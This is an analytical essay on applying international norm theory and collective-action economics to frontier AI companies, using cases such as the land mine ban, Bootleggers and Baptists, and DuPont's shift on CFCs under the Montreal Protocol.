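# Frontier AI companies as the targets of international norms

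## What international norms are, and why companies fit the theory badly

An international norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors of a given kind, whether or not it is law. Examples include the rule that armies spare medical staff and the taboo on chemical weapons. The addressee of a norm is the actor whose behaviour its supporters want to change. In most writing on international politics, that actor is a state, which agrees on a standard with other states and then applies it to its own soldiers, officials and firms.

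Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) does not fit this arrangement well. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. There are only a few such companies, most of them in the United States and China, and they decide what to build and, largely, when to release it. Governments and campaigners therefore increasingly make their requests directly to the companies. This might make a norm easier to establish, since only a few organisations have to accept it, but it might also leave the norm dependent on their commercial strategies. The usual theory of how norms spread is about states, so it needs some revision before it can be applied to these companies.

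### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) sets out that theory as a life cycle with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" distinguishes norms from behaviour that is regular only because of habit or convenience. Breaking a norm draws disapproval, and those who break one tend to explain themselves. The paper's example is the American government's explanation of why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to give without an emerging norm against mines.

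The justifications actors give are evidence of a norm, and this evidence is distinct from their behaviour. A norm can exist while important actors break it, and an actor can comply for reasons unrelated to the norm. The distinction is useful for studying companies because they often justify themselves in public. If a developer explains why it has dropped a safety test, the explanation is evidence both that the developer knew others expected the test and that the expectation was not strong enough to make it keep the test.

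Norm entrepreneurs drive the emergence stage. They have firm views about how others should behave and set out to persuade them. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and used it to promote the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, though they add that many entrepreneurs act in what they have newly come to see as their own interest. Entrepreneurs, who must ultimately convince governments, name and dramatise a problem so that people see it differently. They also need a platform, which may be a campaign group built for the purpose or a standing body such as the United Nations (UN), whose other work then influences the norms it promotes.

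A norm reaches a tipping point when enough governments have adopted it. The studies that Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of the states in the system have done so. Women's suffrage reached the threshold around 1930, when 20 states had accepted it, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines had the support of 60 states, again roughly a third, by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 behind the Ottawa treaty by that December. They offer the fraction as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict at what point they will.

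The cascade follows the tipping point. Until 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. In this stage, norms spread through socialization. States that have adopted the norm, together with international organisations and campaign networks, praise states that join and censure those that do not, sometimes also using sanctions or aid. Finnemore and Sikkink name three motives for giving way: a government wants to look legitimate, it wants to belong, and its leaders want others to think well of them.

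In the final stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm. Few now debate whether women should vote, for example. Much of this happens through the professions, where training teaches doctors, soldiers or economists to value certain things before they hold office, and repeated practice becomes habit. Many norms never get this far. The temperance movement, for instance, shared many of its organisers with the suffrage movement but never reached the tipping point.

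Which states adopt a norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's goal suffers without it. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without the support of every critical state, as the land mine ban did even though the United States refused the treaty.

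### Where the theory needs states

Finnemore and Sikkink explicitly limit their scope to norms for the behaviour of states. They acknowledge in a footnote that environmental activists sometimes bypass governments and lobby polluting companies, as in the campaign against McDonald's plastic clamshell boxes. Much of what has happened in frontier AI fits this exception, because the norms are aimed directly at companies.

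The first problem is that counting states can overstate a norm's reach among companies. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65, and that many governments could endorse a rule for frontier AI without any of them having a frontier developer on its territory. A count can just as easily understate an initiative's reach. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred or more were party to none. By that count, the initiatives are far from the tipping point. But the seven states are the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

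Counting companies does not fix the method. A third of six companies is two, and there is no body of evidence that adoption by two companies leads the other four to follow. The one-third figure is a regularity found among states, and no underlying theory justifies applying it to companies.

The motives behind peer pressure among states apply unevenly to companies. Legitimation, as Finnemore and Sikkink describe it, works through citizens, who judge their government partly by what foreigners say about it, so a government that others shun has more trouble staying in power. A company instead has customers, investors, staff and regulators. Any of them can punish it, but they want different things, and an investor may well reward a company for ignoring an expensive norm. The wish to belong is probably also weaker among competing firms. Esteem looks more promising, because Finnemore and Sikkink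 base it on the psychology of individual leaders, and a few very visible people run the frontier developers. The influence of professions might carry over too, since researchers who move between companies could take a sense of proper practice with them, much as economists took theirs into the World Bank.

Companies fit the model worst at its legal steps. Many treaties enter into force after a set number of ratifications, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest using that moment as a rough sign that a norm has reached critical mass. Companies cannot ratify treaties, and John Ruggie, a political scientist and former UN special representative on business and human rights, describes in *Multinationals as global institution* how treaties reach them. International human rights law puts the duty on states, and each state has to ratify the treaty, enact it in its own law and enforce it. Ruggie thought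 this was a poor route, largely because states compete to attract and promote investment and so hesitate to burden the firms that bring it.

Attempts to set international rules for companies directly have mostly failed. Negotiations on a UN code of conduct for multinationals began in the 1970s and ran for more than a decade before governments gave up. In 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to adopt draft norms for companies that its own expert body had written. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to set up a working group on a binding treaty.

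Ruggie also raises the difficulty that the law generally treats a multinational as separate companies in separate jurisdictions, not as a single entity. The French oil group Total, for example, had nearly 900 subsidiaries and affiliates. This problem is probably milder in frontier AI. A developer may have offices on several continents, but its leaders decide at headquarters whether to train or release a model. That puts the decision within reach of the home state, where the company is based and which has the strongest legal hold on it.

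In the texts they have agreed on AI, governments take on obligations themselves but only make requests of the companies whose conduct is at issue. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed themselves to bring their digital legislation into line with international law by 2030, but only "called on" technology companies to respect international human rights. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, likewise "encourages" the private sector to obey applicable law.

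### What a critical company would be

The idea of a critical state applies to companies better than the one-third rule does. A company would be critical if the norm could not achieve its goal without it. Which companies are critical depends heavily on the norm.

Under a norm that developers should publish the results of their safety tests, each company that publishes adds to public knowledge, and one that refuses leaves a gap without undoing what the others have done. Under a norm against building some dangerous capability at all, every company able to build it is critical, because any one of them can defeat the purpose. The norm against land mines is a misleading guide to this second case. A country that gave up mines made some fields safer whatever the United States did, so the norm could achieve much of its purpose without a critical state. A ban on creating something that could do worldwide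 damage achieves much less if one company able to create it refuses to comply.

The set of frontier companies also changes quickly. New states are rare, but a company can reach the frontier or fall behind it in the time diplomats take to agree on a text. A list of critical companies drawn up at the signing may be out of date before the norm has any effect.

The critical company might also be one that doesn't build models. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) list the firms that developers depend on: NVIDIA and TSMC for chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing. A norm meant to limit very large training runs might be better addressed to these suppliers than to the developers.

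A company could also be "critical" in the other sense, by having moral standing. One known for caution might influence its rivals as Mandela's South Africa influenced other African governments. But rivals have reason to discount its example, because a rule it already meets is easier for it to follow than for them. States also suspect each other of backing rules out of self-interest, but companies competing in the same market are likely to suspect this first.

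### Companies as makers of rules

A separate literature treats companies as sources of rules rather than as their targets. Scholars call this private authority, meaning rule-making by non-state actors that others accept as legitimate. Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter shaped the subject with their 1999 edited volume, *Private Authority and International Affairs*, which examined how firms cooperate to set standards that the rest of an industry then treats as binding. Three years later, Rodney Bruce Hall and Thomas Biersteker widened it in *The Emergence of Private Authority in Global Governance*, a collection that covered market authority, the moral authority of campaign groups and religious movements, and the illicit authority of mafias and mercenaries.

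Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014) draws the distinction most useful for AI, between delegated and entrepreneurial authority. Authority is delegated when states hand a task to a private body. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, governments let private auditors verify the emission cuts claimed by projects in developing countries. A private body has entrepreneurial authority when it writes rules without such a mandate and others choose to adopt them, as many companies did with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for counting a firm's emissions. A developer that publishes a safety policy is attempting the entrepreneurial kind, but the policy has authority in Green's sense only once other companies adopt it. If a legislature then required every developer to follow that policy, the authority would be delegated, and the company could no longer withdraw the policy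 at will, even if its text stayed the same.

Ruggie argues that multinationals have substantial authority over themselves. The head company sets standards for the whole group and, by contract, for its suppliers. It can demand labour and environmental conditions abroad that an importing government could not impose without risking a challenge under trade law. Shareholders in a large listed company have limited rights and often hold the stock only briefly, so Ruggie concludes that the company exercises this authority on its own behalf. He still insists that states hold public authority over companies on their soil. Disney, for example, had to give the Chinese government a majority stake in its Shanghai resort.

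In AI, this private authority has already clashed with a government. Chesterman mentions the public quarrel in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked that Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. In this case a company was proposing a norm to a state. Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle does not rule this out, but they did not write with it in mind.

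*Business and human rights* (Deitelhoff and Wolf 2013) traces how firms that had violated human rights norms later committed to them and in some cases promoted them. It connects this change to places where states lack the capacity or the will to provide public goods, so outsiders turn to companies to provide them. This explanation only partly applies to frontier AI, because the United States and China are not weak states. Where they leave frontier AI to the companies, the reason is at least as much a lack of will as a lack of capacity, and a government that has the capacity can change its mind.

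### Companies that resist

Companies can do more than promote norms. In *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance*, Bartley sorts the evidence by whether companies support international rules, inhibit them or provide their own. He warns against studying only one of these roles, because the same firm may play all three. It can impose decent private standards on its suppliers while lobbying against stricter intergovernmental standards.

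In the study of norm contestation, an antipreneur defends the status quo against a proposed norm, either by rejecting the norm outright or by conceding a little to protect the rest. A saboteur tries to keep a norm from taking effect after others have accepted it. The large tobacco companies took both roles, one after the other. Ruggie reports that when the World Health Organization began to negotiate its tobacco control convention, they disputed its right to hold the talks, told developing countries that the treaty would harm their sovereignty and growth, and offered voluntary programmes as a substitute. The convention still opened for signature in 2003, and some 170 countries ratified it. As individual countries began to act on it, the companies sued under investment treaties. Philip Morris lost its cases against Australia and Uruguay.

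Self-interest alone does not predict which role a company will choose, because the content of a rule can outweigh the advantage it would give over rivals. Bartley cites Helen Callaghan's study of European Union directives on company law. British firms backed rules that exposed managers to takeovers. They already faced takeovers at home, and the rules would make it easier to take over firms abroad. By the same logic, German firms should have backed a directive on worker participation, since they already had high levels of it and their competitors did not. But they joined British firms in opposing it, because they feared it would limit their freedom abroad and strengthen labour at home.

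Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept AI regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. This resembles the antipreneur who concedes a little. A company's general endorsement of regulation is therefore weak evidence of what rules it will accept, much weaker than its position on a particular clause.

### The frontier in December 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all headquartered in California. Meta and SpaceX's AI division also train large models in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the companies doing so in China. The best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Almost every company that would need to accept a frontier norm is therefore based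 in the United States or China, which makes both countries critical states for such a norm whatever other governments do.

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, says these companies decide on their own what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A year earlier, in *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argued that the most important division in AI may be between public and private power, not between East and West or North and South. Machine learning began in publicly funded universities, yet by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked. As a result, users have an interest in restraint but lack leverage, which is held by companies that have no interest in restraint if it reduces their profits.

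Chatham House reaches a similar view by looking at regulators. It finds that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions and have commercial reasons to resist transparency requirements, limits on capability and outside verification. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and technical staff to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. The paper concludes that durable international governance may come only after a crisis.

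The claim that companies have no interest in restraint is too strong. In its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic held to a restriction despite the objections of a very large customer. It may have had commercial reasons, such as its standing with staff and other buyers, but if so, restraint and profit were not simply opposed. Deitelhoff and Wolf describe companies that became promoters of norms, which would be hard to explain if restraint and profit were always opposed.

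States still have power over privately controlled AI, as Chesterman is careful to say. American export controls on advanced chips have shown that Washington can restrict who gets the computing power for frontier models. China broke up some of its largest technology companies in a campaign from 2020 to 2023, splitting Alibaba into six and wiping trillions of dollars off share values, a loss that Chesterman doubts Washington or Brussels would accept. But this kind of state power depends on who holds office. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the trained numbers that make a model work. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. By the autumn of 2026 the same administration had provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, which was formally voluntary and included a classified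 testing process. A developer planning two years ahead could not have inferred from any one of these measures what its home government would want next.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that norms work better in concentrated industries, because a few large companies are easier to find, persuade and watch than thousands of small ones. They also have the engineers and money to change how they work. Bartley summarises research by Alexander Ovodenko, who noticed that the most effective environmental treaties seem to cover industries dominated by a few firms. The treaty on ozone-depleting gases phased out CFCs, which a handful of chemical companies made, but left exceptions for a pesticide used by strawberry growers, a much more fragmented industry. The Minamata Convention restricts industrial uses of mercury but makes exceptions for the millions of small-scale gold miners. The pattern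 is similar when activists bypass governments. Campaigners against genetically modified food effectively drove it out of British shops by pressing a small number of supermarket chains, but had far less success with the more scattered American chains.

The rival expectation is that concentration makes a norm depend on what suits the companies. Ovodenko recognised that dominant firms also have the power to block or rewrite a rule. The mercury treaty was to have covered lead and cadmium too, until well-organised industries lobbied against it. They accepted a treaty limited to mercury, for which manufacturers already had alternatives in some uses. In the 1990s, twelve American chief executives sought worldwide protection for intellectual property. According to Susan Sell's account, which Bartley cites, they got 95 percent of what they asked for in the resulting trade agreement. A less cheerful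 explanation of Ovodenko's pattern is therefore that treaties work in concentrated industries when the companies have a profitable way to comply, and that treaties that would hurt them are either never written or made harmless to them in the drafting.

Both accounts predict that a few companies can adopt a norm quickly, so the evidence that can distinguish them comes after adoption. If concentration helps, a company should keep a commitment even when doing so delays a product or loses customers to a rival, and its peers and home state should make it hard to leave. If norms depend on commercial strategy, companies will keep the terms that fit their plans and loosen the rest when the market changes, whether or not they announce it. Each account could also describe a different stage of the same norm, if every company signs within a few months and the text changes a year later.

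## How the number of companies changes the incentive to accept a norm

Each company that follows a safety norm spends time or money on it, but much of the benefit goes to others. A developer that delays a model for more testing, for example, lowers the risk of an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. Its rivals benefit whether or not they test their own models. Economists call this kind of benefit a collective good, because those who provide it cannot keep it from those who don't. Each company would therefore like the others to follow the norm without having to follow it itself.

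Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that small groups handle this problem better than large ones, mainly because each member has a larger stake. In his model, a member will pay for the good alone if F > C/V, where F is the fraction of the group's gain that the member receives, C is the cost and V is the gain to the whole group. Suppose a set of safety tests costs 10 to develop and saves the industry 60. If the industry had three equal companies, each would receive 20 of that saving and would be willing to develop the tests alone, but if it had twenty, each would receive only 3 and would not.

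Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would provide the whole collective good alone. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes, and it won't provide the good without coercion or a separate reward for those who help. In an "intermediate" group, no member would provide the good alone, but each would notice if another stopped contributing. A company in such a group may keep contributing because it expects the others to stop if it does, or it may gamble that they won't. Olson thought the outcome was indeterminate. Frontier AI, with perhaps a dozen serious developers, is probably an intermediate group for most norms, so his theory allows for cooperation but doesn't predict it.

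Much of his evidence that small groups are effective comes from committees. In one large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, and the others averaged 14. Committee members are in a quite different position from companies competing in a market.

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) gives three further reasons why small numbers help states that deal with each other repeatedly to cooperate. First, bargaining is easier because there are fewer interests to identify and reconcile. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to settle, with the crisis of 1914, which involved many. Second, monitoring is easier, and a small group is less likely to include a member that cares little about the future or cannot tell cheating from compliance. Third, punishment is easier to direct at the offender. With two players, one can answer a breach with its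 own and hurt only the offender, but among twenty the same response hurts everyone and can spread the defection it was meant to deter.

The argument about bargaining applies best to AI companies, because there are few enough of them for their chief executives to meet around one table. Monitoring is harder than the small number suggests, because companies train models in private. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of two racing firms by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Punishment is awkward even among six companies, because a developer that responds to a rival's skipped safety test by skipping its own adds to the danger for all of them.

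### The smallest coalition that gains

After a hockey stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green, a teammate announced that he would wear a helmet whatever anyone else did. Schelling (1973) observes in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that the teammate still did not wear one. Players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and one said that they would all wear helmets without complaint if the league required it.

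Schelling defines a number k for such situations, the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. In a simple example, each company that complies with a norm loses c and gives every company, itself included, a benefit b. Then k is the smallest whole number for which k times b exceeds c. If b is 3 and c is 10, to use invented numbers, a company that complies alone loses 10 and receives only 3. Three compliers receive 9 each and still lose, but four receive 12 each and come out 2 ahead, so k is 4.

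Companies that stay out do better still, since they receive the 12 and pay nothing. Whether a member stays therefore depends on what the others would do if it left. If one of exactly four members leaves, the remaining three lose money by continuing, so they will probably stop, and the company that left gets nothing instead of 2. If one of five members leaves, the other four still gain by continuing, so they have no reason to stop, and the company that left gets 12 instead of 5. An agreement with more members than the minimum is less likely to collapse when one leaves, but each member has more reason to leave.

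This helps to explain an odd result in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998), which proves, for a simple version of this problem, that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. What counts as small depends on the problem, and three countries can be too many for one while 200 are few enough for another. In the example, if each company's compliance were worth 6 to everyone, two compliers would be enough and a third would be tempted to stay out, so having few companies does not guarantee that all of them will participate.

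The example has so far treated companies that stay out as harmless free riders. In a competitive market, they can also take business from companies that comply. An outsider here means a producer that has not accepted the norm and can take business in this way. If there are two outsiders and each costs every complier a further 2.5 in lost business, the cost of complying rises from 10 to 15. Five compliers then only break even, so at least six must comply for them to gain.

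How much outsiders matter to a coalition depends on what it is trying to achieve. Schelling compares a lighthouse with a limit on whaling. Shipowners benefit from a lighthouse if enough of them share its cost, however many others use it for free, but whalers can't gain by keeping to a limit if enough others ignore it. He also imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 100 owners had one vessel each, 90 of them could keep the harbour clear by running their ships a third of the time, since that would leave 30 of their ships and the 10 others in use. Adding 20 owners would raise the number who have to take part from 90 to all 120.

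Many proposals for frontier AI assume that binding a few companies is enough to govern the capability. This is reasonable for norms such as sharing methods for testing models, which, like a lighthouse, are useful even if only some companies contribute. A limit on what anyone may build is more like a limit on whaling. Binding a few companies may stop being enough when a newcomer enters the industry, because it can build what the limit forbids even if every member complies.

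### The power to block, and to collude

In a small group, each company's choice has a large effect on the others, which gives it a reason to comply but also lets it block an agreement. In the example with two outsiders, any one of the six compliers can end the agreement by leaving. The other five would then face three outsiders, and their cost of 17.5 would exceed their benefit of 15. In an industry of a thousand small firms, one departure would hardly matter.

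A company that has not yet joined also has a strong bargaining position. With six compliers and two outsiders, each complier gains 3. If one outsider joins, the benefit to each complier rises to 21 and the cost falls to 12.5, so each of the original six gains 8.5 instead. Together, the six gain 33 more than before, and the newcomer can ask for much of that in return for joining, either as money or as concessions such as softer wording, a later deadline or an exemption for a product it is about to launch.

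Olson expects hard bargaining of this kind wherever a group needs every member to take part. He distinguishes "inclusive" groups, which welcome new members because one member's benefit takes nothing from another's, from "exclusive" groups, where whatever a non-participant gains the others lose. Firms form an inclusive group when they lobby for lower taxes, but an exclusive one when they limit output to raise prices, because a firm that doesn't cut back can take the others' customers. Each firm then has reason to hold out for a larger share, and the agreement may fail even though all of them would gain from it. AI developers could similarly be an inclusive group when they exchange warnings about misuse and an exclusive one when they agree to delay their next models.

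A delay also resembles a cartel's behavior. In Olson's account, a firm with a quarter of an industry's output has reason to restrict its own production if a one percent cut in total output would raise the price by four percent or more. One of a thousand equal firms would almost never have reason to do so. Concentration therefore makes joint restraint feasible for profit as well as for safety, and Schelling warns that the people solving a problem of this kind may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly". The two can look the same from outside, which is one reason why, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains, a pause required by law raises fewer antitrust concerns than one that competitors arrange among themselves.

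### Raising rivals' costs

This section has so far treated compliance as a sacrifice that a company makes for a shared benefit. A company may also support a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more than itself, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed this strategy for a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones, and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss, and it can be profitable immediately even if every rival stays in business.

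The strategy is profitable if it raises the price at which the leader can sell its original output by more than it raises the leader's average cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule adds 2 to the leader's unit cost, 5 to its rivals' unit cost and 4 to the market price customers pay. The leader then earns 2 more on each unit it sells, and its rivals earn 1 less. If the leader had been earning 8 a unit, it would now earn 10, and it could lose up to a fifth of its sales before it was worse off.

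Salop and Scheffman cite the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage contract seems to have hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones. A compulsory product standard can work the same way and may cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

Much of the cost of an AI safety rule is fixed. A test programme for a new model costs roughly the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it burdens companies with few sales the most. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs, such as wages. Unlike a variable cost, a fixed cost gives a rival no direct reason to raise its prices, so the leader benefits mainly if the cost drives some rivals out or discourages new ones.

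Rivals must also be subject to the rule. If a company outside the rule keeps selling cheaply and the price rises by only 1 instead of 4, the leader in the example loses 1 on each unit. A company that accepts a norm for this reason has a commercial interest in seeing it extended and enforced. That can help people who want the norm for better reasons, but the company will lose interest once the norm cannot bind the competitors it cares about.

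*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models. A leading company could expect to bear a licensing rule more easily than a newcomer could. But a company that believed such models were dangerous would also request licences, so the request alone does not reveal the motive.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

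Often both motives are present, in different people. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, named this arrangement after the supporters of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised while working in government to meet industry representatives who feared that he might get rid of costly rules.

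Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* made the stronger claim that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act and then monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers bring money and care about the details of the regulation. They would have opposed a ban on drinking on Sundays, for instance, because they wanted to limit competition without reducing drinking.

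Yandle's best example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this, as did the producers of dirty eastern coal, who would otherwise have lost sales to cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions would have served the environmental purpose without protecting the eastern producers. The wording of a rule can show interests that its supporters' speeches leave out. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs raises the same question of motive.

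The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours private governance of AI over public regulation, applies the theory to AI safety, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that fierce competition gives those developers a motive to seek protection. As evidence of competition, it cites five or six companies that have taken turns at the frontier, another ten close behind, and a fall of about 80 percent in quality-adjusted prices since 2023. This shows why a developer might want a burdensome rule, but the institute does not identify a rule that a developer obtained in this way.

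Companies' lobbying fits poorly with the theory that strong rules mainly benefit the leading companies. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a survey of public positions, concluded that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree. Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced models. Anthropic first asked for amendments and was neutral on the final version, while Elon Musk, who ran xAI, endorsed it. Anthropic supported a later California bill, SB 53, which the survey describes as particularly light. If the theory were right, more of the leaders should have asked for SB 1047. The record fits better with companies that expected a strong rule to cost them more than it would bring in, though support for a light rule could still be an attempt to head off a heavier one.

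### What the models leave out

Schelling assumes identical players, so only the number of companies that comply matters, not which ones. Olson allows for differences and thinks they help, because a member with a very large stake may provide the good alone. Smaller members then enjoy the good without contributing, which he calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of two AI firms. Under the strategy it studies, only the leader shows restraint. It advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the firm that is behind always races.

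People seem to behave somewhat like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. They were playing a stylised game and had no company to lose, but the result suggests that the company most likely to break a norm may be one that is struggling to keep up, even if the leaders are sincere.

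The models also treat the benefit as known. In the first example, a company that estimated b at 1 instead of 3 would expect no gain until eleven companies complied, so it would refuse to join a coalition of four that the others thought worthwhile. Developers disagree about the dangers of their own products by at least that much. They may even disagree about which game they are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about states, describes a dispute over whether the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too. In a trust dilemma there is no motive to free ride, so the task is to assure each side that the other has stopped.

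The cost of following a norm can also depend on how many others follow it. Schelling points out that a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look cowardly, but nobody thought a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league required. Similarly, an investor who would punish one developer for a late release might accept it if every developer had to wait. If so, c would fall as the norm spread, and a model that holds c fixed would miss this effect.

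Governments can change these incentives more directly. With b at 3 and c at 10, a company that complies alone is 7 worse off than if it had not, so a fine of 8 would make compliance its best choice whatever the others did. With two outsiders and a cost of 15, the fine would have to exceed 12, and it would not affect outsiders in another country. A government can also weaken the incentive to comply. If it awards its largest contracts to whichever developer delivers first, every developer loses more by waiting.

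## The Montreal Protocol and the makers of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that don't burn and are only slightly toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic circuits. Fewer than half a dozen large chemical companies dominated the business. The biggest was DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont opposed broad limits on CFCs for a decade, then supported an international agreement in 1986. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year later.

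The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of an environmental treaty that worked, and only a few companies had to accept it. DuPont's change of position contributed a good deal to its success, though scholars still disagree about why the company changed.

### A decade of resistance

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory that CFCs rise slowly into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases their chlorine. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer, though nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

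DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It asked Congress to wait two or three years while scientists tested the theory, partly with industry funding, and warned that more than 200,000 American jobs depended on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe how quickly the market moved away from CFCs despite this campaign. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and other large brands did the same. By 1978 the US government had banned nearly all remaining aerosol uses.

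The ban left American producers with unused capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than ten years. European producers, including ICI in Britain and Atochem in France, kept their aerosol customers because their governments had rejected the American approach. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20 percent of the world market. From then on, DuPont insisted that any further limits be international.

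DuPont had also looked for substitutes, spending some $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It found several workable compounds, but they cost more to make, and customers wouldn't pay more while they could still buy CFCs. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its limits beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped to organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The Alliance had to do little, because public interest had faded, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) notes that DuPont and ICI both stopped their research on alternatives in 1981.

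### DuPont changes sides, and ICI does not

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, far faster than any model had predicted. The cause was still in dispute, but the image of a hole in the sky revived the issue. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Meanwhile, the EPA said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the Alliance's director both thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

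That September, DuPont announced that it now supported a protocol to limit worldwide CFC emissions, though it still saw no immediate hazard at current levels and did not propose to phase CFCs out. The company believed that it could introduce substitutes in volume in roughly five years if it had "the necessary incentives", which neither customers nor regulators had so far provided. Its statement implied that the substitutes would follow regulation.

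ICI and the other European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted the world to pay for it. They accepted a ceiling on production only if it left room for some growth. They already dominated the export market, and because much of their output still went into aerosols, they would have spare capacity to export as that use declined. An aerosol ban would have raised their costs but not those of DuPont, which had lost its aerosol business years before. Britain, France and Italy had been the main opponents of such a ban, and ICI was Britain's largest industrial firm. West Germany was more willing to act. DuPont wanted assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

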